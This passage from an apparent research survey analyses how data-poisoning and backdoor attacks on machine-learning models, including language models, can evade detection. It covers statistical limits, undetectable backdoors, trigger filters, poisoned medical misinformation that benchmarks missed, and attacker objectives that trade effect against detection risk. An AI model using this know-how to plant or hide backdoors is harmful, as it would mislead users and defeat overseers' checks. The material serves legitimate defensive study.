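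Cachin had meanwhile proposed a definition that involves no count of changes. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, a 2026 paper on hiding messages in text, credits him with the first information-theoretic model of steganographic security, in 1998. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution P of covers and the distribution Q of altered objects:

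> KL = ∑ P(x)·ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

If the KL divergence is 0, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure. Filler shows that if it is at most a small number c, a warden who never raises a false alarm misses at least a fraction e^−c of the messages. The definition applies directly to poisoning. In the example of 10,000 records with a χ² of 1, the KL divergence is 0.02, so an observer who never raises a false alarm misses at least 98% of attacks.

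Perfect security requires Alice to generate objects that follow the distribution of covers, so she must know that distribution exactly. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, nobody knows the distribution of digital media that well, so all practical systems are imperfect. Text from a language model is an exception, since the model gives the probability of every word. A poisoner could use this only where honest contributions come from the same model, which is not true of text collected from the web.

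For imperfect steganographic systems, the safe message length follows the same square-root scaling as the number of poisoned records. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the first conjecture of this law to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. In his simplest version, where the cover is n independent binary pixels, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists for large enough covers if the message grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if it grows more slowly. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested the law on real pictures with three hiding methods and four detectors, and the results agreed closely with it.

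*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) relaxes the independence assumption, extending the law to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for more general networks of elements if the dependence between them fades quickly with distance. The conjecture might not help with a social or citation graph, because most pairs of nodes are only a few steps apart.

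The law is also not universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models the safe message length grows in proportion to n, depending on which methods count as realistic. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) adds that the content of a cover matters, since a smooth picture hides much less than a textured one. The formula for poisoned records accounts for content through χ², which is higher for the same edit in data where such values are rare.

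### A limit on the attacker's effect

In steganography, a sender can hide a message perfectly because the receiver has a secret key that the warden lacks. Poisoned data, however, has to work on the victim's training program, which has no secret key and which the observer can also run.

Suppose the attacker wants the trained model to make one particular error, such as classifying a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. The observer can train a model on the suspect dataset, show it the photograph, and call the dataset altered if the model answers "dog". This is a test like any other, so its advantage over guessing cannot exceed TV:

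> Pr(error after the attack) − Pr(error on clean data) ≤ TV.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. If a model trained on clean data would make the error 2% of the time, an attack that keeps TV below 0.10 can raise that rate to at most 12%. Conversely, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time has a TV of at least 0.88, and an observer who knows the target can detect it with at least 94% accuracy. This observer needs no more computing power than the victim, so the limit also applies to the weaker definition that covers only fast tests.

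The inequality seems to rule out an attack that is both reliable and indistinguishable from clean data. For example, the single-picture attack by Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in every trial. If a model trained on clean pictures nearly always classifies these targets correctly, TV is close to 1 for each target, even if the poisoned picture looks ordinary to a reviewer.

### The role of a secret target

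But the test requires the observer to know which photograph to check. Suppose there are T possible targets, and let Qₜ be the distribution of datasets after an attack on target t. An observer who considers all the targets equally likely has to tell P from the mixture

> Q̄ = (Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_T) / T.

This mixture can be close to P even if every single Qₜ is far from it.

In a hypothetical example, a model memorises a table with one yes-or-no label for each of 10,000 customers. Each label has a 2% chance of being wrong through an honest mistake, independently of the others. The attacker picks one customer at random and makes sure that customer's label is wrong. The attack always succeeds. An observer who knows which customer to check has an advantage of 0.98 and is right 99% of the time.

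Suppose the observer doesn't know the target but does know every customer's correct label. The observer finds about 200 wrong labels, give or take 14, and has to decide whether the attacker planted one of them. χ² is 1/0.02 − 1, or 49, for a single target, but 49/10,000, or 0.0049, for the mixture over all 10,000 possible targets. TV is therefore at most 0.035, so no test is right more than 52% of the time.

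The division by 10,000 is possible because attacks on different customers leave unrelated traces. In general, the mixture's χ² is the average over all pairs of targets s and t of

> ∑ Qₛ(D)·Qₜ(D) / P(D) − 1.

If the traces are unrelated, this is zero for every pair of different targets. Only the T pairs with s = t, out of T², then contribute, which leaves 1/T of the usual single-target value. If the traces have something in common, pairs of different targets contribute too. An attacker who uses the same fake account for every target, or always adds a kind of record that clean data never contain, gains nothing from keeping the target secret.

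The data-processing inequality still holds for the mixture. For any one customer, the probability of a wrong label rises only from 2% to 2.0098%, far less than the limit allows. The attacker gets an error for the customer of their choice, and the observer cannot check for that without knowing which customer the attacker chose.

The protection weakens if the observer can guess the target. If the observer gives one well-known customer a 30% chance of being the target, then checking that customer's label gives an advantage of about 0.29 and an accuracy of about 65%. A short list of plausible targets is a weakness for a poisoner, much as a short secret key is in steganography, where the key determines which pixels carry the message. Ker showed that a warden who can try every key can defeat a short one, and that the square-root law holds only if the key's length grows at least in proportion to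 the message's.

Backdoors have secret targets, because the observer doesn't know the trigger. But a secret trigger helps hide the poison only if similar patterns also occur in clean data. A rare string that appears in 250 documents and always precedes gibberish stands out even to an observer who has never seen it before.

### Observers with limited computing power

TV allows for observers who can run any test at all, including one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers usually consider only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n of the problem. Two families of distributions, Pₙ and Qₙ, are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test A, the advantage

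> |Pr(A answers "altered" on Pₙ) − Pr(A answers "altered" on Qₙ)|

eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power of this kind. The largest possible value of this expression is TV if the test may take any amount of time. A sufficiently small TV therefore implies computational indistinguishability, but the reverse isn't true.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to models. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. An honest company runs an agreed training algorithm. A dishonest one produces a model and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can change the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest company's models from the honest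 company's.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers two kinds of observer: black-box observers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and white-box observers, who can also inspect the model's weights. It proves that a dishonest company can backdoor any model without black-box observers being able to detect it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography also depends on. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who has seen backdoored inputs also can't use them to make new ones.

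For white-box observers, the proofs cover only certain networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. They assume that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), are hard. Under that assumption, an observer who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the company claims to have used still can't detect the backdoor efficiently. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, since an observer can work out from one backdoored input how to make others. In most networks, training also changes the weights that stay random in these ones, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that.

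*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the boundary between the two definitions. It proves that, in networks with a particular kind of random first layer, a trainer can plant backdoors of limited strength that even an observer with unlimited computing power could not detect. Stronger backdoors do change the distribution of the weights. The paper suggests that only impractically slow tests may be able to detect this change, but does not prove this.

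### Why a dishonest trainer is not a data poisoner

These theorems do not show that data poisoning can be undetectable. In the white-box case, the dishonest company trains on exactly the data the client supplied and cheats only in its choice of random numbers, so an observer who inspected the training data would find nothing wrong. A poisoner instead controls some of the data, but neither the training nor the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably fail their white-box test, since existing defences can find statistical traces of them.

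The remedies differ too. A client could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed algorithm. This would stop the dishonest company, but a company that trained honestly on poisoned data could supply the same proof.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument for one kind of poisoning. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger, and suppose V affects training only through the labels (or desired responses) of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works, the trained model misbehaves on inputs that satisfy V and behaves normally on the rest, so the training program has learned V from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of their own can run the same program and learn V too. If V is too hard for any efficient program to learn, poisoning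 can't install the backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule depended on a secret only the attacker knew. In the learnable version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Kaneko also tried three published text attacks. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model followed the rule on new inputs and how accurately the defender reconstructed the rule. Chance is 50%. The attacker and defender used the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

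| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word patterns (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on the inputs they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. (Sixteen numbers would be far too few for real cryptography, but this kind of rule is already hard for the gradient-based training that both sides used.)

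The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing the poisoned data, and it assumes the defender has examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Getting those labelled examples can be harder than reconstructing the rule from them. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. Kaneko obtained the defender's labels by running a trigger-search tool and checking how the backdoored model responded to its suggestions. This worked for up to eight strings, though it took more examples from three strings on. With ten strings, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem also excludes attacks in which the attacker adjusts the content of the poisoned inputs to suit the secret rule, such as the image attacks of Shafahi and colleagues, which optimise the pixels.

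### Backdoors and natural features

Both definitions of indistinguishability assume that P is known, but an observer may not know what clean data look like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

Two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, support this. In the first, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures. The labels stayed correct, and the pictures remained fairly realistic. A model trained on them tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. In the second, the researchers left the data unchanged. Because of the way ImageNet shows tennis balls, adding a small one to a picture of something else can make a model classify the picture as a tennis ball. An attacker could use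 the ball as a trigger without having planted anything in the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the claim but don't prove it as a theorem. In a simple version, suppose the attacked data has distribution Q, in which many cats wear hats, and the observer thinks clean data could also have this distribution. If A is the set of outcomes a test flags, the test flags attacked data with probability Q(A). It flags clean data with the same probability if the clean distribution is Q. So no test can have both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate for every clean distribution the observer considers possible. An observer who knew how often cats wear hats in clean photographs could rule Q out, and this limit would no longer apply.

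Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation, and others that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which an attacker cannot easily avoid without weakening the attack. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's performance on examples with that feature improves when the training data contain one more such example. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

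They reason that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger first. But every dataset, including a clean one, has a strongest feature, so finding it doesn't show whether an attack took place.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An observer who can't tell whether an attack took place may still be able to undo it. In the example of the 10,000 customers, the observer who knows all the correct labels can correct the 200 or so wrong ones. This undoes the attack if the attacker planted one of them, and does no harm otherwise.

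Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this approach to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs. They build on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An attacker who had made the program fail on one particular sum would gain little, because the program would rarely be given that sum to compute.

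The same idea can work for a model that is accurate on average but may contain a backdoor. To classify a suspicious input, the defender queries the model on random inputs that are related to it but individually look like ordinary data, and combines the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can defeat that by corrupting the answers throughout the neighbourhood, but corrupting answers on ordinary inputs would lower the model's accuracy, which the defender could measure.

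The strongest version of the guarantee requires the distribution of the cleaned model to be close in total variation distance to a fixed distribution of clean models, whether or not the original model had a backdoor. By the same inequality that limits a poisoner, the attacker can then raise the probability of any chosen error by at most this distance.

The guarantee makes no assumption about how the backdoor got into the model, so it could also cover one planted by poisoning. However, the proofs require the true labels to at least approximately follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

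## Leaving the trained model's ordinary behaviour unchanged

Many observers never see the training data. A hospital that licenses a language model, for example, may only be able to test the finished model. To the hospital, an attack is unnoticeable if the poisoned model does as well on those tests as a model trained on clean data, however crude the edits were.

An integrity attack needs this kind of stealth because the errors it causes matter only if the victim keeps using the model. A seller who poisons a shop's recommendations gains nothing if the shop finds the new model worse than the old one and discards it.

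An availability attack can't leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, because it aims to cause the kind of damage that people test for. In the availability attack by Sun and colleagues, for example, the attacker tries to lower the average precision of link prediction over a whole test set. Average precision measures how well the model ranks true edges above false ones, and a victim would probably check it too.

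But a victim who sees a bad score may not realise that an attack caused it. Halder and colleagues could measure the damage because they had a matching model trained on clean text. A victim without one knows only the perplexity of their own model, and may blame a difficult task or poorly chosen settings.

### A limit on lost accuracy

Let θ₀ be the parameters that the victim would get by training on the clean data, and θ⋆, as before, the parameters from the altered data. If P is the model's performance on a clean test set T, the usual limit is:

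> U(D̂ | D) = P(θ₀; T) − P(θ⋆; T) ≤ δ.

*BadNL* (2020), which studies backdoors in text classifiers, compares the backdoored model with a reference model trained only on clean examples. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) explains that the backdoored model's test accuracy should stay close to the clean model's to hide the backdoor. "Close" can be a loose standard. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) presents an average drop in accuracy of 1.8 percentage points as proof of stealth.

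*MaSS* applies the same idea to knowledge graphs. Its experiments measure both how often the attack succeeds and whether the model still works normally on other queries. The natural test is to train one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one, then compare how well they rank true facts unrelated to the attack.

Average accuracy over many facts can hide side effects on facts related to the target. Suppose the false facts about Ana's employer lead the model to place 30 of her colleagues in Oslo as well as Ana. If the test set contains 20,000 facts, including where all 30 colleagues live, these errors lower accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

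The chosen errors themselves are even harder to see. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, the victim tests it on 10,000 cases, and the attack makes it wrong on five that it would otherwise have got right. Accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the result depends on which cases happen to be in the test, is

> √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points, six times the drop. A bigger test makes this worse if the number of chosen errors stays at five, because the drop shrinks faster than the standard error. With a million cases, it would be a sixtieth of the standard error. And if the target is a photograph that only the attacker has, it won't be in the test set at all, and accuracy needn't fall.

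A victim who had a clean model could test both models on the same 10,000 cases and compare their answers one by one. But training is partly random, so two models trained on the same clean data will also disagree on some cases. If they disagree on 200 and each is equally likely to be right, their scores will typically differ by about √200, or 14 cases, by chance alone, so a difference of five would not stand out.

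Breaking the results down by group helps when the errors are concentrated. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cases concern one rare disease, and the attack cuts accuracy on them from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, which is one standard error. Within the group, the standard error is 3 points, so the 30-point drop is ten standard errors. But the victim has to think of the right group or check many groups.

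### Backdoors that ordinary users set off

A backdoor can pass every accuracy test and still be discovered in use. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that a text backdoor has to escape the notice of both the company that runs the model, which can filter incoming text, and the users, who may trigger the backdoor by accident. They propose a measure for each.

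The detection success rate measures how often a filter finds the trigger in an input. The filter deletes one word at a time and calculates the perplexity of what remains. An out-of-place word makes a text less predictable, so deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply. The filter flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity, and detection succeeds if the trigger is among them.

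The false triggered rate measures how often something similar to the trigger has the same effect. Let S be a phrase that is part of the trigger but not the whole of it. Its rate is

> FTR(S) = Pr(the model gives the attacker's label to x + S),

calculated over texts x whose true label is a different one. The rate for a trigger is the average over five such phrases.

The table compares three attacks on IMDB film reviews and on tweets labelled for toxicity. The rare-word attack uses a single odd word as its trigger. The sentence attack on IMDB uses "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". SOS, the paper's own attack, requires several ordinary words to appear together. Performance is accuracy for IMDB and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the tweets.

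| Dataset and attack | Performance on clean texts | Attack success | False triggered rate | Detection success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, none | 93.46% | – | – | – |
| IMDB, rare word | 93.33% | 96.33% | – | 99.96% |
| IMDB, sentence | 93.41% | 95.97% | 63.85% | 0.04% |
| IMDB, SOS | 93.49% | 95.66% | 8.35% | 1.00% |
| Twitter, none | 93.89% | – | – | – |
| Twitter, rare word | 93.98% | 99.97% | – | 69.60% |
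| Twitter, sentence | 93.94% | 99.98% | 88.00% | 0.00% |
| Twitter, SOS | 93.89% | 99.97% | 8.89% | 0.09% |

Performance on clean texts is nearly the same across the attacks, but the attacks differ clearly on the other two measures. On IMDB, the phrase "I have watched this movie with my friends" set off the sentence backdoor 94.41% of the time, almost as often as the full trigger did.

The false triggered rate applies only to texts that contain such a phrase. Yang, Lin and colleagues insert the phrases into test reviews because too few contain them naturally. If one negative review in 1,000 contains one, a rate of 64% means about six errors in 10,000 negative reviews, which an accuracy test would miss. A website that processes a million negative reviews would misclassify about 640 of them this way, and some of their writers might complain.

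A clean model makes some of these errors too. When the researchers inserted the full trigger or parts of it into reviews, their clean model gave the attacker's label to between 5.8% and 6.9% of them. SOS's rate of 8.35% is only about two points above the clean model's. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same correction to the attack success rate by subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. It reports that most of the apparent success of backdoors triggered by writing style or sentence structure did not come from the backdoor.

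The filter flags a tenth of the words in every text, poisoned or not, so it can remove a trigger but can't show that anyone planted one. For the sentence attack, detection counts as a success only if the filter flags more than half of the trigger's words. An average tweet in the dataset has 17 words, so the filter flags only two or three even after the attacker adds a short sentence. That can't be more than half of a trigger with six or more words, so the 0.00% detection rate for Twitter is little evidence of how natural the sentence looks.

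Two studies from 2026 measured false activations on ordinary requests. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored language models wrongly reacted to between 0.8% and 1.2% of 5,000 general queries when the trigger was one word, and to 0.2% or 0.3% when it was two. Their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. Hu and colleagues found false activations on clean prompts in at most 0.02% of samples before post-training, and none in any of their models after it.

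The importance of a false activation rate depends on the number of requests. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 2,000 false activations daily. Even zero false activations in 5,000 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. Random requests also contain few phrases that resemble the trigger, so those phrases need a separate test.

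### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

The attacker doesn't always need a trigger. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text for language models, by adding false, AI-written medical articles. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned.

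A likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many questions, most of them unrelated to the planted misinformation. A similar experiment shows how much the choice of question matters. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on either clean or poisoned answers about real patient notes. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary tests. The table gives each model's accuracy on three medical benchmarks, with the clean model first.

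| Subject of the fine-tuning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Drug combinations | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

Yang, Jin and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned models as performing similarly, but two of the gaps are more than three standard errors wide. Scores fell by 6.5 points on PubMedQA after the drug attack and by 3.7 points on MedMCQA after the vaccination attack. The poisoning may not have caused the PubMedQA drop, since the three clean models also differ from one another by up to 6.1 points on that benchmark. The MedMCQA drop is harder to explain that way, because the clean models are within 1.3 points of one another. With one model for each condition, the experiment can't rule out chance differences between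 training runs.

Asking about vaccines would expose this poisoned model immediately, because it recommended vaccination for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for the clean model. Poisoned models can still pass standard tests, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing models for misinformation directly and comparing their answers with medical knowledge bases.

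Alber and colleagues proposed a screen of this second kind. It compares the medical claims in a model's output with the relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. In their simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and Artsi and colleagues report that about four in five of its alarms were correct.

That second figure depends on how common harmful content is. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, the screen must have wrongly flagged a little over a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a model's passages were harmful, the screen would flag about nine harmful passages and more than 200 harmless ones in every 1,000. The screen also can't distinguish false claims caused by poisoning from the model's ordinary mistakes. It could protect patients from both, as long as nobody has poisoned the knowledge graph.

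### Stealth on one side only

An attack that is hard to notice in the model can still be easy to notice in the data. The rare-word attack on IMDB changed accuracy by 0.13 points, less than one standard error on a test set of 25,000 reviews, yet the filter found the trigger in nearly every input. The filter would probably also find the trigger in the poisoned training texts, since they contain the same word, but Yang, Lin and colleagues tested it only on inputs to the finished model.

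An attack can also pass an inspection of the data but noticeably change the model's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts in WN18RR, every remaining fact was genuine, so a maintainer who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But one model's Hits@10 fell by nearly a third, which a test would have shown. The sentence backdoor is a milder example, since it gets past the perplexity filter but ordinary reviews can also trigger it.

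Stealth in the data and stealth in the model's behaviour are not fully independent. Training a model and testing it is one way to test the data, so a small total variation distance between clean and altered data also keeps the behaviour of the resulting models close. Weaker forms of data-side stealth, such as passing a filter or preserving a statistic, do not guarantee this, and normal model behaviour guarantees nothing about the data.

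### Evidence for both claims

To show that an attack is stealthy on both sides, a researcher has to test the same altered dataset and the models trained on it, because improving one kind of stealth can worsen the other. SOS reduces false triggering by adding texts that contain only some of the trigger words and keep their correct labels. If the two labels are equally common, the settings in the paper call for six times as many of these texts as of poisoned ones, and all of them contain words inserted at random positions. (SOS also controls how the model trains, so it goes beyond data poisoning.)

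To test whether poisoned data goes unnoticed, the researcher needs to name an observer and design the attack with knowledge of that observer's tests. For text from the web, it also matters whether the poison reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted content survives web crawling and data curation. Poison that the filters remove can't affect the model, but surviving them is weak evidence of stealth if they were built to remove spam and duplicates.

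The researcher needs several models trained on clean data and several trained on poisoned data, to see how much performance varies without an attack. Hu and colleagues trained only one clean model of each size, using the same procedure as for the poisoned models. Its abilities matched the poisoned models' at every stage.

To show that poisoning hasn't meaningfully reduced accuracy, the researcher should show that the whole confidence interval for the loss of accuracy lies below δ, the largest loss allowed. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss even a large one. Suppose δ is 0.5 percentage points, both models are about 90% accurate, and each has its own test set. The researcher then needs roughly 28,000 cases per model, even if the measured difference is zero. Testing both models on the same cases usually takes fewer.

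The tests also have to cover inputs close to the target or trigger and compare the model's error rates on them with those of clean models. Even then, the evidence applies only to the behaviour tested, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find.

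## Writing stealth into the attack objective

A noticeability measure can be used to score a finished attack, but an attacker who wants a low score will consider the measure while choosing the edits. A researcher looking for the worst possible attack has to do the same. The attacker's optimization problem can include the measure as a hard constraint, a penalty, a budget of summed risks, or a feasible set of data that certain detectors accept.

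### The four forms

In each form of the objective, the attacker can influence the model only through the victim's training and must usually also stay within a perturbation budget Δ. The forms differ in how they treat noticeability.

| Form | Attacker's problem | Guarantee | What the search must compute | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Maximise J(θ⋆) subject to U(D̂ \| D) ≤ δ | The score never exceeds δ | U for each candidate dataset | U and δ |
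| Penalty | Maximise J(θ⋆) − λ·U(D̂ \| D) | No fixed limit on the score | U, and its gradient if the search follows gradients | U and λ |
| Risk budget | Maximise J(θ⋆) subject to ∑ρ(e) ≤ δ over all edits e | The individual risks add up to at most δ | ρ for each possible edit | ρ and δ |
| Feasible set | Maximise J(θ⋆) subject to every added record lying in F | The chosen detectors accept every added record | Each detector's score and threshold | The detectors and their thresholds |

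The weight λ is the price of noticeability, or how much effect the attacker would give up to lower U by one unit.

The forms overlap. A risk budget is a hard constraint in which U is the sum of the risks. A feasible set is a hard constraint in which δ is zero and U is the number of added records that the detectors reject. A penalty that becomes infinite when U exceeds δ is also a hard constraint.

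The guarantees cover only the chosen measure. A risk budget gives a more useful guarantee if each ρ is the true probability that the observer catches that edit. Then δ also limits the probability that the observer catches at least one edit, unless the edits make one another easier to notice.

The search method limits the choice of U. The adaptive attack by Jo and colleagues adds edges one at a time and only has to recalculate the score for each candidate. Banerjee and colleagues likewise assume only that the attacker can query the plausibility and risk of a fact. A gradient-based search needs a measure that responds to small changes in the values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does not respond to them, because it depends only on the order of the values and so stays the same until one value overtakes another.

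### An example with six edits

Suppose an attacker can choose among six edits, and that both their effects and their risks add up. (In real poisoning, effects may not add up, because the victim retrains on all the edits at once.)

| Edit | Effect | Risk | Effect − 10 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| C | 3 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| D | 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| E | 2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
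| F | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

With a budget of two edits, the attacker picks A and B, for an effect of 9 and a risk of 1.1. With a risk budget of 0.5, A is too risky and B would use up the whole budget, so the attacker picks C, D, E and F, for an effect of 8 and a risk of 0.37. A penalty with λ = 10 leads to the same four edits, since only they have a positive value in the last column.

If the risks are independent probabilities of detection, the observer catches at least one edit 80% of the time in the first attack and 33% of the time in the second. The second attack uses twice as many edits and has a ninth less effect. An attacker who needs an effect of 9 could still do better than A and B, because B, C and D have the same effect with a risk of 0.7.

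Now suppose C and D give the same person two different birthplaces, and the contradiction adds 0.4 to the risk of any attack that includes both. The combined risk of C, D, E and F rises to 0.77, which is over the budget. The attacker's best choice is now C, E and F, with an effect of 6 and a risk of 0.27. The penalty leads to the same choice, because these three score 6 − 2.7 = 3.3, while the original four score 8 − 7.7 = 0.3. The budget of two edits still leads to A and B.

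The two methods can also lead to different choices of edits. Suppose there is no contradiction, but all the edits come from one account, and each pair of edits adds 0.03 to the risk. Four edits make six pairs, so C, D, E and F now have a risk of 0.55. Under the risk budget, the attacker picks C, D and E, with an effect of 7 and a risk of 0.44. Under the penalty, the attacker picks C, D and F, with an effect of 6 and a risk of 0.31. Replacing F with E would add 1 to the effect and 0.13 to the risk, which would raise the penalty by 1.3 at λ = 10. The budget gives the attacker no reason to keep the risk below the limit, whereas the penalty grows with any added risk.

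When edits interact, the attacker can no longer score each one separately. Six candidate edits can be combined in only 64 ways, but 50 can be combined in more than 10¹⁵. The attack by Banerjee and colleagues subtracts each new fact's risk from the remaining budget if risks are additive. Otherwise, it has to recalculate the risk of the whole set after every addition.

Their search also optimizes a slightly different objective from the one in the problem it is meant to solve. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of edits and learns from a reward at the end of each. The reward is the drop in the target's plausibility multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of added facts. A longer attack can therefore earn a higher reward than a shorter one that does slightly more damage, even if both are within the budget.

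### When a penalty and a constraint agree

Suppose an attack S maximises J − λU for some positive λ. Then any other attack S′ satisfies

> J(S′) ≤ J(S) − λ·[U(S) − U(S′)].

If S′ is no more noticeable than S, the term in brackets is zero or positive, so S′ has no more effect than S. The solution to the penalised problem is therefore also the best attack under a hard limit of δ = U(S).

The Lagrange multiplier method described in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* works for any set of options and doesn't require differentiable functions. Any solution it finds is a true solution of the constrained problem, but it may not find a solution for every limit.

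In the example, λ = 10 gives C, D, E and F. This is the best attack for any limit of at least 0.37 but below 0.70, where B, C and D become possible. The penalty and the limit of 0.5 therefore give the same attack.

The best attack for a limit of 0.9 is B, C, D, E and F, but no value of λ produces it. Edit B has 8 units of effect per unit of risk, while A has 8.33, so any value of λ low enough to make B worthwhile makes A worthwhile too. As λ falls past 8.33, A is added to the attack and the risk jumps from 0.37 to 0.97. The table shows some of the limits, with the original risks.

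| Limit on risk | Best edits | Effect | Can a penalty find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | C | 3 | No |
| 0.12 | C, F | 4 | Yes |
| 0.22 | C, D, F | 6 | Yes |
| 0.37 | C, D, E, F | 8 | Yes |
| 0.72 | B, C, D, F | 10 | No |
| 0.87 | B, C, D, E, F | 12 | No |
| 0.97 | A, C, D, E, F | 13 | Yes |

In the example, 17 attacks (counting no edits as one) cannot be made more effective without adding risk, or less risky without losing effect. An attacker using a penalty can find only seven of them.

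These 17 attacks form the Pareto front, the set of best possible trade-offs. On a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and effect on the vertical axis, the penalty for a given λ selects the point that a straight line of slope λ touches first when lowered from above. If the front is concave, so that each extra unit of risk adds no more effect than the last, every point is touched by a line for some λ. If the front has a dent, no such line touches the points inside it, so the penalty can't select them. The best attack at a risk of 0.87 is in a dent, because its effect is 12 and the line joining the attacks with risks 0.37 and 0.97 has a height of 12.17 there.

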